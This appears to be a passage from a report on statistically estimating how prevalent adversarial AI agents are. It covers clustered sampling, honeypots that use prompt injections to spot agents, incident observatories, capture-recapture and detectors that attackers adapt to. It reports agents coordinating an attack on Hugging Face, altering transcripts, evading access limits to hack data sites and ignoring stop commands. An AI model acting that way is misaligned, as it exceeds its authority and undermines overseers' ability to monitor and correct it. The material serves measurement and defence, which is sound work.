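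They also show that, for a fixed number of runs, testing more tasks with fewer runs each gives a more precise estimate. In their example, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing 10 tasks 40 times each. However, the formula they recommend for confidence intervals treats every run as independent, which is the mistake Zhou and colleagues warn against.

Both studies measured whether the models succeeded at tasks, and ρ could be very different for adversarial behavior. If a model misbehaves at random in one run out of 10,000, ρ is zero, but if it always misbehaves on one task in 10,000 and never on the others, ρ is one. Prevalence is the same for both models, and a sample that contains no misbehavior can't be used to tell them apart.

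The same problem affects estimates of false-positive rates. Leong's 4,160 harmless sessions came from 13 models that set off the detector at very different rates, so the effective sample size for predicting the false-positive rate on a new model is closer to 13 than to 4,160.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had intended to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the events of July 7 to 13 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

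OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. The share that attacked depends on the denominator:

| Population | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

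The range in the first row assumes between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, because the published report gives no exact number. The figure of over 90% is closer to a success rate than to a prevalence, since it describes what agents did after finding the board. Some of the 533 may have participated only briefly.

About 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. An estimated 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which gave many agents the same reason to look for ways to cheat. They could also read one another's messages. About 20% of the agents on the board participated until one of them reported a breakthrough on July 11, and within hours more than 90% were participating.

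The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of at least 96 of them (about 7%). Such alterations also make labels based on transcripts less reliable. All the alterations they found were small tests. They consider 7% an underestimate because their search missed some cases that they found in other ways. The figure can't be generalized to all the agents OpenAI launched, because the investigators mainly reviewed agents that had used the board.

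Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lack a small part of the run, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates to be covered and could redact the report. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope, so the counts don't show how often such behavior occurs.

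The transcripts were also too long for the three investigators to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and they made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewing agents had lied, but could not rule it out. The count of about 700 attackers came from this kind of review.

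Running the same reviewer again would not have helped much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an answer by one model are worth only one to two independent ratings. Having people check a random sample of the reviewer's decisions would have been more informative.

### Calm periods and bursts

An audit on July 8 would probably have found no agents attacking Hugging Face. If it had covered 30,000 agents, the rule of three would have put prevalence below 0.01%. That bound would have been correct for July 8 but useless as a forecast for July 11.

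Suppose a company's agents all behave well on 98 days out of 100, and 3% of them are adversarial on each of the other two. Average prevalence is 0.06%, but prevalence on any given day is either 0% or 3%. If the company audits its agents on ten random days, it has an 81% chance of missing both bad days, even if it reviews every agent on the days it picks.

Here the clusters are days. After 30 days without a case, the rule of three shows only that bad days make up less than 10% of all days, and even this assumes that the days are independent and conditions stay the same. A new model or a new channel between agents would make the earlier days unrepresentative of later ones. Small daily samples are therefore better than one large audit. If 3% of agents are adversarial on a given day, reviewing 200 agents that day would find about six of them.

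### Prevalence per run, agent and cluster

Suppose that 100 of a million agents are adversarial in some week. The agents belong to 10,000 operators, each with 100 agents, and every agent completes 336 runs. The same prevalence per agent could come from two very different situations:

| | One operator's agents, in every run | One agent from each of 100 operators, in one run each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of runs | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
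| Share of agents | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Share of operators | 0.01% | 1% |

Someone estimating how many tasks will go wrong needs the share of runs that are adversarial. A business that deals with other people's agents would want the share of agents, which indicates how likely the next agent it deals with is to be adversarial. The share of operators matters most to whoever has to fix the problem. If one operator runs 100 adversarial agents, suspending one account would stop them all, but if 100 operators run one each, fixing the problem would require 100 separate investigations.

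The Hugging Face attack can be counted as roughly 700 adversarial agents or as a single incident at one company. Neither count shows how many separate causes there were. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the attack as much larger than previously believed, because earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two agents. Counts of malicious skills in skill marketplaces have the same problem, since a single actor was behind over half of those that one study confirmed.

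### Sampling clusters first

Household surveys usually select areas first and then households within them, because visiting homes scattered across a country is expensive. Reviewing agents similarly requires some initial work for each operator, however many transcripts are reviewed. Before judging an operator's transcripts, a reviewer may need permission to read them and has to learn what the operator told the agents to do.

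Reviewers commonly select operators with probability proportional to their number of agents, then review the same number of agents from each. An operator with 1,000 agents is ten times as likely to be selected as one with 100, but each of its agents is then a tenth as likely to be reviewed, so every agent has the same overall chance of being reviewed.

The best number of agents per operator depends on ρ and on costs. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for repeated runs that also applies here:

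agents per operator = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (cost of adding an operator / cost of reviewing an agent)]

If adding an operator takes five hours, reviewing an agent takes five minutes and ρ is 0.5, the best number of agents to review per operator is about 8. With 1,000 hours, reviewers could then check about 1,400 agents from 176 operators, which would provide as much information as about 314 independent agents. If they reviewed 100 agents per operator instead, they could check 7,500 agents from 75 operators, but these would provide only as much information as about 149 independent agents.

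The confidence interval also has to account for the clusters. One way is to resample whole operators at random, with replacement, and recalculate the estimate thousands of times, so that the spread of the results includes the differences between operators. If the sample contains no cases, every recalculation gives zero, so a safer upper limit is three divided by the number of operators. This limit is 1% for 300 operators and requires no assumption about ρ.

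Kalton and colleagues warn against copying a design effect from one survey to another, because it depends on how many members each survey takes per cluster. When clusters differ in size, they replace the average cluster size, m, with a weighted average: the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. In their example, clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households have an average size of 20 but a weighted average of 26.

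*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. But Wiz's Gal Nagli said he had directed an agent to register a million accounts, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). If the 1.5 million include those accounts, the other owners have an average of about 30 each, and about two-thirds of a random sample would belong to Nagli. With ρ at 0.5, a sample of 30,000 accounts would then be worth fewer than five independent ones for conclusions about agents beyond the 1.5 million. It would be better to treat Nagli's million as a separate group and sample the rest.

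Researchers may also disagree about which agents belong together. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. *MoltGraph* similarly found that no X account had more than four agents, except the site creator's, which had 2,328. But one person can have many X accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 31% of owner accounts had no followers, which suggests that people may have created them just for Moltbook.

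Names and behavior suggest much more clustering. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that 31% of 22,020 early agents were in groups of three or more with the same base name. *Agents in the Wild* found signs of a shared operator for 13.7% of 27,270 agents, including 136 that posted the same text 2,411 times. But these methods can also group unrelated agents. One of the largest name groups was 125 agents called some version of "Gpt", and the repeated text was a command for creating a cryptocurrency token, which separate owners could have copied. A researcher who can't tell whether grouped agents share an operator should calculate the interval with and without these groups and report the wider one.

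If all of a company's agents run the same model, they form a single cluster when the company estimates how they will behave after the next model update. One cluster gives no information about variation between models, so the company needs data from several models or versions to calculate an interval.

### When one case leads to the rest

Correlation makes prevalence harder to estimate from a sample of clusters, but it can make cases much easier to find. If 100 adversarial agents in a million are unrelated, reviewers picking agents at random need about 10,000 reviews to find the first and nearly a million to find them all. If all 100 contact the same server, reviewers who find one may be able to find the other 99 by searching for agents that contacted that server.

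This worked well in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later found that the agents in this set had written only about 25% of a sample of messages about the attack. A search for the message board's name then produced 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues checked 100 random messages from the board and found that agents in the combined set had written 99 of them.

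Reviewers have to check each agent that a search finds, because a link to a known case doesn't prove adversarial behavior. For example, about 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board did not join the attack.

Cases found by following links need different inclusion weights from cases drawn at random. Suppose 100 of a million agents are adversarial, and all 100 use the same server. If reviewers draw 30,000 agents at random, each one stands for about 33 agents. The reviewers will typically find three adversarial agents, which gives the correct estimate of about 100. If they then use the shared server to find the other 97 and give all 100 cases a weight of 33, the estimate rises to about 3,300.

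Survey statisticians solve this with adaptive cluster sampling, which weights each linked group by its chance of discovery. A random sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 agents. When it does, the estimate is 100/0.95, or about 105. The estimate is zero in the other 5% of samples, so it averages 100 across all samples. Its standard error is about 22 agents, compared with 57 for an estimate that ignores the links. The method requires the search to find the whole group, whichever member the reviewers find first.

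## Estimating when there is no list of agents

All the methods so far require a known population. The open internet doesn't have one, because anyone can run an agent without telling anybody. Researchers can count only the agents that leave traces in places such as decoy servers, other services' records or user complaints. This count can prove that adversarial agents exist and set a minimum for their number. To estimate prevalence from it, researchers also need to know how many agents could have left a trace and how often adversarial ones do.

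### Decoys for AI hackers

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, that a defender sets up to attract attackers. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that honeypots have no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious and false alarms are rare. This holds for finding attackers of any kind, but finding AI agents is harder because nearly all the visitors are ordinary bots that follow fixed scripts.

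*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy built for this purpose at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers adapted an existing honeypot that imitates a server with remote login, and placed it at ten internet addresses in various countries. They added prompt injections to the text that visitors see, with instructions for any language model to enter a specific meaningless command. Ordinary bots can't interpret written instructions, so the researchers count a visitor that obeys as a "potential" AI agent.

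A curious person might also follow the injected instructions, so Reworr and Volkov measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read the text and type a reply. Most ordinary bots are as fast as agents, so speed alone would not identify an agent. Reworr and Volkov count a visitor as "confirmed" if it both follows the instructions and answers quickly. One visitor followed the instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, and they think it was probably a person.

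The project has kept running, and Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard publishes the totals:

| Source | Counts up to | Interactions | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reworr and Volkov | January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not stated |
| Palisade Research dashboard | December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Mittelsteadt and colleagues | Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

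The numerator is 14, the number of attempts in which a visitor obeyed the injection. These attempts came from only seven internet addresses. Two of the addresses account for six of the attempts, differ only in their last digit, and may well belong to the same operator.

Potential agents accounted for about 0.00008% of interactions by December 2025. Their share of attackers could be much higher, because ordinary bots attack repeatedly. One address made 156,368 attempts. If attackers averaged 1,000 attempts per address, there would be about 16,600 addresses, and the seven with potential agents would be 0.04% of them, which is 500 times potential agents' share of interactions.

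Nobody has an independent record of which visitors were agents, so the honeypot's error rates are unknown. A false-positive rate of one in a million interactions would produce about 17 potential agents by December 2025, more than the 14 on the dashboard. The three confirmed agents are more credible than the potential ones.

Sensitivity is also unknown and may be falling. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, note that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, and that attacking agents can sometimes recognize a honeypot. The honeypot recorded no new potential agents in more than four million interactions after December 2025. Such agents may still be rare, fewer of them may respond to the test, or the result may be due to chance. The first 16.6 million interactions yielded seven addresses. At that rate, we would expect about two more in the next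 four million, with roughly a one in six chance of seeing none.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues take the low numbers to suggest that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force. That inference is reasonable for mass attacks on weakly protected servers up to early 2026, since even a sensitivity of 10% would imply only about 140 such attempts by agents. But the honeypot misses agents that attack other kinds of service or choose valuable targets, as well as human hackers who use AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were targeting one company and had no reason to visit a random server.

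A company can get a better denominator by placing decoys inside its own network, where it knows how many agents it runs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest using files or accounts that no agent has permission to use, so that any agent that opens one has exceeded its authority. The company could then calculate the share of its agents that opened a decoy. This share would still leave out adversarial agents that never came across a decoy and include agents that opened one by mistake.

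### Traces on other people's services

Agents also leave records on services not designed to detect them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of a security service that scans web addresses for its users. The study, published by the AI research organization Transluce, found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. The agents appear to have used the service to get around restrictions on their internet access.

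Cable and colleagues rate their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. They find clear signs of agents from March 6, 2026, when one made increasingly elaborate attempts to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The evidence from November 2025 is weaker: bursts of simpler requests for theme-park statistics and Thai government data, which may have come from different agents.

On three occasions, agents that could not get data by normal means tried to break into the site that held it:

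| Target | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | May 25–26 |
| Data USA, a provider of public statistics | May 28 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 |

The agents had been working on ordinary data retrieval, not hacking. Cable and colleagues link the second and third attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. They describe all three attempts as minor and found no evidence that any succeeded. But on the day they published, the Australian prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. If this was the same incident, as Cable and colleagues think likely, the public records had shown the attempt but not its success.

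The data here count scans, and nobody outside the developer knows how many agents made them. One agent could easily request dozens of scans for a single task. Dividing three attempted intrusions by 30,000 scans gives 0.01%, which isn't a prevalence, because an attempt can involve several scans and the 30,000 were included only for looking like agents' work. A useful denominator would be the number of agents that had a data-retrieval task, or the number of such tasks, but only the developer has those figures.

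Many of the scans may also belong to one campaign. From mid-April, thousands of them targeted many of the same data sources as the OpenAI agents, which were also active on a public wiki. The scans and the wiki activity both dropped sharply on the same day. If one developer's agents produced most of the traffic, even 30,000 scans provide little information about other developers' agents.

The study misses private scans, agents that used other services, and any agent whose requests looked like a person's, so it is more useful for dating the behavior than for measuring how common it was. It shows agents getting around restrictions at least two months before the other incidents researchers had reported.

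### Reports from users

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looks for incidents that users share publicly. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations that showed an AI system acting against its user's wishes. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count "scheming-related" behavior that is only covert or only misaligned. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop. In another, an agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

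The search covered October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026, and narrowed the posts down in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The 0.4% obtained by dividing 698 incidents by 183,420 posts is not the share of AI systems that scheme. A language model had already picked out those posts as suspicious, and people rarely post about runs in which nothing went wrong. The paper states that it has no denominator.

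The numerator is uncertain too. If Claude gave just one irrelevant post in 200 a score of 5 or higher, that would produce about 900 false reports, as many as it found in total. To validate the scores, the centre compared Claude with two human reviewers on 52 posts. Claude agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other, but 52 posts are far too few to establish an error rate as low as 1 in 200. Even with no false positives among 52 irrelevant posts, the rate could be almost 6%. Claude gave 516 of the 698 incidents a score of exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

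The paper's most striking result is the trend. The centre found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of the topic doesn't fully explain the increase. But the number of incidents found depends on three factors:

incidents found = agent runs × incidents per run × share of incidents that the search finds

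Only the second factor measures how often agents misbehave. The total would rise 4.9-fold if each factor rose by 70% (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7), or if people ran 4.9 times as many agents that behaved as before. Several companies released more capable agents during these months, and OpenClaw appeared in November. The centre's statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the rise, but they can't separate the three factors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could be responsible.

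Later counts show how much the trend depends on the starting month. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which continues the project, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). June must therefore have had roughly 160 incidents, about half the 319 in the month to March 12. If the observatory's method stayed the same, the count rose about fivefold between the first month of the study and July, but hardly changed between the month to March 12 and July. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for the year so far, an average of about 230 a month through July.

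These counts miss incidents seen only by people who don't use X or by professional developers whose employers forbid them to share transcripts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. The gap is probably largest for covert behavior, which users often miss. Some reported incidents, however, may be ordinary mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the request, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that such misunderstandings could explain many of the more harmful cases.

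Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their approach with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report side effects of medicines. A few convincing reports can reveal an unexpected side effect, but they can't show what share of patients experience it. Many patients never report, and publicity about a medicine can bring in more reports even if its effects haven't changed. Prescription figures give a rough idea of how many people took a drug, and researchers can then study a defined group of patients. Outside researchers have no comparable figure for agent runs. The observatory is therefore better suited to finding new kinds of misbehavior than to measuring how common they are.

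### Overlapping lists

Investigators with two incomplete lists of cases can use the overlap between them to estimate how many cases both lists missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one organization lists 60 malicious agents and another lists 50, with 30 agents on both lists. The first organization found 30 of the second one's 50 agents, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all malicious agents, its list of 60 implies a total of 100. In general, let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the lists, m the number of agents on both, and N the total. Then n₁/N should be about equal to m/n₂, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

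N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The lists contain 80 different agents between them (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are on neither. Chance variation gives the estimate a margin of error of about 16 agents.

The calculation assumes that agents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. Suppose there are really 200 malicious agents, 100 noisy and 100 quiet. The organizations independently find 60% and 50% of the noisy agents, but neither finds any quiet ones. The lists again have 60 and 50 agents, with 30 on both, so the estimate is still 100, half the true number. A researcher could not detect this error from the lists alone.

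Finding a few of the quiet agents doesn't help much. If the organizations find 6% and 5% of them, the lists grow to 66 and 55 agents, with about 30 on both, and the estimate rises only to 120. The size of the error depends on how closely each agent's chances of appearing on the two lists are related. If a₁ and a₂ are the average chances and c is their covariance across agents, then:

expected estimate ≈ N × a₁a₂ / (a₁a₂ + c)

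If agents that escape one list tend to escape the other, c is positive and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high, and c is negative, when each organization looks where the other doesn't. For example, if one mostly monitors email agents and the other mostly coding agents, their lists would overlap little, and the estimate could include many unseen agents that don't exist.

The researcher must also recognize when two entries describe the same case. Missing ten of the 30 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 150. *Fishing for phishes* (Weaver and Collins, 2007) applied capture–recapture to two major lists of phishing sites, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. One scam can appear under many web addresses, so Weaver and Collins counted blocks of neighboring internet addresses and grouped phishing attempts that behaved alike into scams. They also warned that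 the lists may overrepresent certain kinds of phishing. If both lists overrepresent the same kinds, the estimate is too low.

A researcher could try the same method with AI incidents. The page *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. If 22 of these were also among the centre's 698, the estimated total would be 698 × 44 / 22, or about 1,400. The two lists would first need to use the same definition and cover the same period. Even then, most cases would be listed only because someone noticed and described them, so the estimate would mostly leave out misbehavior that nobody notices.

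A small overlap is also hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public catalog, contained only a small fraction of their incidents. This could mean that many incidents are on neither list. But it may only show that the two sources collect different kinds of incident, because the database relies heavily on news stories, which rarely cover an agent that edits the wrong file. Combining user complaints with server records would be more informative, because a server can record an agent's actions even when its user doesn't notice them.

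### AI-enabled malware in security telemetry

Security companies have a partial substitute for a list. Their software runs on customers' computers and sends back records, called telemetry, of the files it finds there. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) used telemetry to examine how much AI-enabled malware reaches real targets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 known samples and searched for them in the telemetry. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers.

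Unit 42 concludes that real attacks are a fraction of what public collections of malware suggest. Its evidence supports this for the samples it examined, most of which were research demonstrations, tests of security products, or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product. But the 3% is a share of known samples, so it doesn't measure what share of malware uses AI or what share of computers encounter such malware. If researchers published another 405 demonstrations, the figure would fall to 1.5% even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

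Counting samples also doesn't show how far each one spread. One of the 12, a fake recipe app, appeared at more than 50 organizations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Seven others were versions of a single ransomware program, FunkSec, and the 12 samples represent only five families of malware.

The search could find only exact copies of samples that someone had already identified as AI-enabled. The records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, and the report came out more than a year later, so newer samples in the collection could not appear in them. Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, but this would not count any unidentified malware that got through.

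Even a complete count of the malware that meets Unit 42's definition would provide little information about AI agents. The definition is broad enough to include a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename. In the samples that reached customers, AI had mostly helped attackers write or advertise the malware, which then ran like any other program.

When attackers use agents, the victim's computer may hold no evidence of it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an unusual case in which the company could examine the attackers' development tools because they were still on a device it had access to. In many other incidents, Sophos' telemetry contains no sign of AI assistance, and the company expects AI-assisted attacks to be more common than any security company can prove.

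## Adversaries who adapt to the detector

These counts miss some adversarial agents by chance and others because an attacker hid them. Epidemiologists rarely face deliberate hiding, since a virus can mutate so that a test misses it but can't study the test first. An attacker can study a detector and may then change an agent's behavior until it no longer triggers alerts. A detector's sensitivity therefore depends on how much attackers know about it, and may start to fall as soon as a company begins using the detector.

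### When falling sensitivity looks like falling prevalence

Suppose 1,000 agents in a population of a million are adversarial. A detector catches 90% of those that haven't adapted to it and 10% of those that have. Reviewers remove every false alert. The company measured a sensitivity of 90% before any attacker knew about the detector, so it divides the number of confirmed cases by 0.9 to estimate the total.

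When 90% of the adversarial agents are naive, the detector catches 810 naive agents and 10 adapted ones, and the estimate is 820/0.9, or 911. When only 30% are naive, it catches 270 naive agents and 70 adapted ones, and the estimate is 340/0.9, or 378.

| Naive share | Confirmed cases | Estimated total | True total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 820 | 911 | 1,000 |
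| 60% | 580 | 644 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 340 | 378 | 1,000 |
| 0% | 100 | 111 | 1,000 |

Between the second row and the fourth, the company would report a 59% fall in adversarial behavior, although the number of adversarial agents hadn't changed. Even if that number had doubled to 2,000, the company would still report a fall, because its estimate would be 756.

Dividing by the current sensitivity of 34% would give the right answer, but the company doesn't know that figure. Published tests are little help. Abbasi and colleagues, for instance, used attacks that did not adapt to the detectors, so their results correspond to the 90% in this example.

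### Bounds on prevalence

A company that doesn't know the current sensitivity can still put limits on prevalence. Let q be the share of the population that reviewers have confirmed as adversarial. Apart from chance variation, q equals prevalence times sensitivity, so prevalence is q divided by sensitivity. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, which means that prevalence is at least q. If the company also knows that sensitivity is at least s, then:

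q ≤ prevalence ≤ q/s

With 340 confirmed cases in a million agents, the limits are:

| Assumed minimum sensitivity | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 340 | 378 |
| 50% | 340 | 680 |
| 10% | 340 | 3,400 |
| 1% | 340 | 34,000 |
| None | 340 | No useful limit |

The ranges in the first two rows exclude the true total of 1,000 because the actual sensitivity is below the assumed minimum. Without an assumed minimum, the data are compatible with any number of adversarial agents that the detector never flags. Scanning more agents doesn't help, since the detector would also miss such agents among them.

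Trends are no easier to interpret. If sensitivity is at least 10% and confirmed cases fall from 820 to 340, the total was between 820 and 8,200 before and is between 340 and 3,400 now. These ranges overlap, so the company can't tell whether adversarial behavior has become rarer or more common.

### Adversarial classification

Machine learning methods for data that change over time usually assume that the changes have nothing to do with the detector. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) drops that assumption and describes a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter malicious cases. The adversary makes an alteration only if the benefit of getting past the classifier outweighs the alteration's drawbacks. A spammer, for example, won't change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

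They tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481, a sensitivity of 80%. They then simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked, in three scenarios with different limits on what the spammer could change. The filter missed all 481 messages in the first scenario, 477 in the second and 408 in the third. Spam made up 16.6% of the emails in every scenario, but someone who counted the caught spam and corrected for a sensitivity of 80% would have estimated 0%, 0.2% and 3.1% in the three scenarios.

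Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the spammer's best response. In the first two scenarios it missed 93 and 94 messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before the spammer adapted. In the third it missed 164. This recovery assumes that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and strategy. When they let the two sides keep responding to each other in one scenario, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, so a sensitivity measured in one round would have been wrong in the next.

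If an attack can't succeed without some visible step, a detector that looks for that step could maintain a minimum sensitivity even as adversaries adapt. But harmless agents may need the same step. Leong's memory-poisoning detector looked for a sequence that every successful attack had to include, and flagged 41.2% of harmless sessions.

### The inspection game

Some attackers give up when faced with a detector. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who could gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus (2004) applies it to arms control and public transportation in *Applications of Inspection Games*.

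Suppose an attacker gains g if nobody detects the attack and loses L if somebody does. A company audits each agent with probability a, and an audit detects an attack with sensitivity s. The probability of detection is a × s, so the attacker's expected payoff is:

(1 − a × s) × g − a × s × L

This is positive, and the attack worthwhile, only if:

a × s < g/(g + L)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the probability of detection must exceed a threshold of 10% to deter the attacker. With a sensitivity of 90%, auditing slightly more than 11% of agents is enough. If the attacker adapts and sensitivity falls to 10%, even auditing every agent only raises the probability of detection to the threshold.

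Audits therefore change the prevalence they measure. Suppose the company audits 15% of its agents with a sensitivity of 90%. The probability of detection is 13.5%, so attackers with this gain and penalty stop, and the audits correctly find no cases. If the company then cuts audits to 5% because they seem unnecessary, the probability of detection falls to 4.5% and the attackers return. The company can't use the prevalence measured at one audit rate to predict prevalence at another.

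Audits also change which attackers remain. At a 13.5% chance of detection, an attack is still worthwhile for anyone whose gain is more than about 16% of the penalty. The remaining attacks may be few but more profitable, and possibly more harmful. An anonymous attacker who risks only a disposable account has almost nothing to lose, so deterring them would require a chance of detection close to 100%. Audits also won't deter a model that misbehaves because of a flaw in its training and doesn't weigh the consequences.

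Avenhaus's public transportation example is fare dodging in Munich. If all passengers paid, inspectors would be a waste of money, but without inspectors nobody would have a reason to pay. In the model's equilibrium, inspectors check some passengers, some passengers dodge the fare, and the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997, however, Munich's city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone. If passengers dodged fares at the rate the model predicts, the inspectors were finding only about half of the fare dodging. But Avenhaus says the shortfall could also have arisen because the inspectors didn't take enough account of when and how often people travel.

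### Antivirus verdicts and aging detectors

Antivirus companies have long faced attackers who adapt, and they update their products constantly, so the same file can count as harmless one day and malicious the next. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. They had the service rescan 14,423 newly submitted files daily for more than a year. At least one engine had flagged about half of these files on the first day.

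The 65 engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times on files that stayed the same. About two-thirds of the changes coincided with an update to the engine. In another 15%, an engine with the same version and update date returned different verdicts on consecutive scans. Most changes were reversed the next day.

Researchers usually call a file malicious if some minimum number of engines flag it. The choice of minimum determines how much the changing verdicts matter:

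| Engines required | Malicious on every scan | Changed at least once | Harmless on every scan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 49.0% | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| 40 | 16.5% | 30.2% | 53.3% |

If one VirusTotal engine is enough to label a file malicious, 49% of the files were labeled malicious on every scan, but 91% were on at least one. Requiring two engines removes most of this instability. Yet of the 93 papers that clearly described how they used VirusTotal's verdicts, 50 required only one engine. Zhu and colleagues caution that a stable label may still be wrong.

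A detector that nobody updates can become less accurate as malware changes. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that published results for Android malware detectors were inflated, partly because researchers had mixed old and new apps in the training and test data. A detector trained this way has already seen examples of malware that would have been new to it in real use.

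Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They tested a well-known detector called Drebin and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect detector. Drebin scored 0.85 when they split the apps at random into training and test sets, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones. In the second test, its average score fell from 0.72 in 2015 to 0.51 in 2016 and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018.

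Sensitivity averaged 49% over the first two years of testing and 39% over all four, which implies about 29% in the last two. A researcher who applied the earlier figure to the last two years would therefore have underestimated the amount of malware by about 40%.

These results show that sensitivity can fall sharply without anyone targeting the detector. They don't prove that anyone adapted to Drebin, since malware authors have more reason to worry about commercial products, and new versions of Android and new types of malware would have made the detector less accurate anyway. Kan and colleagues left out the roughly 9% of apps on which few antivirus engines agreed, which probably made the task easier.

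### Random selection

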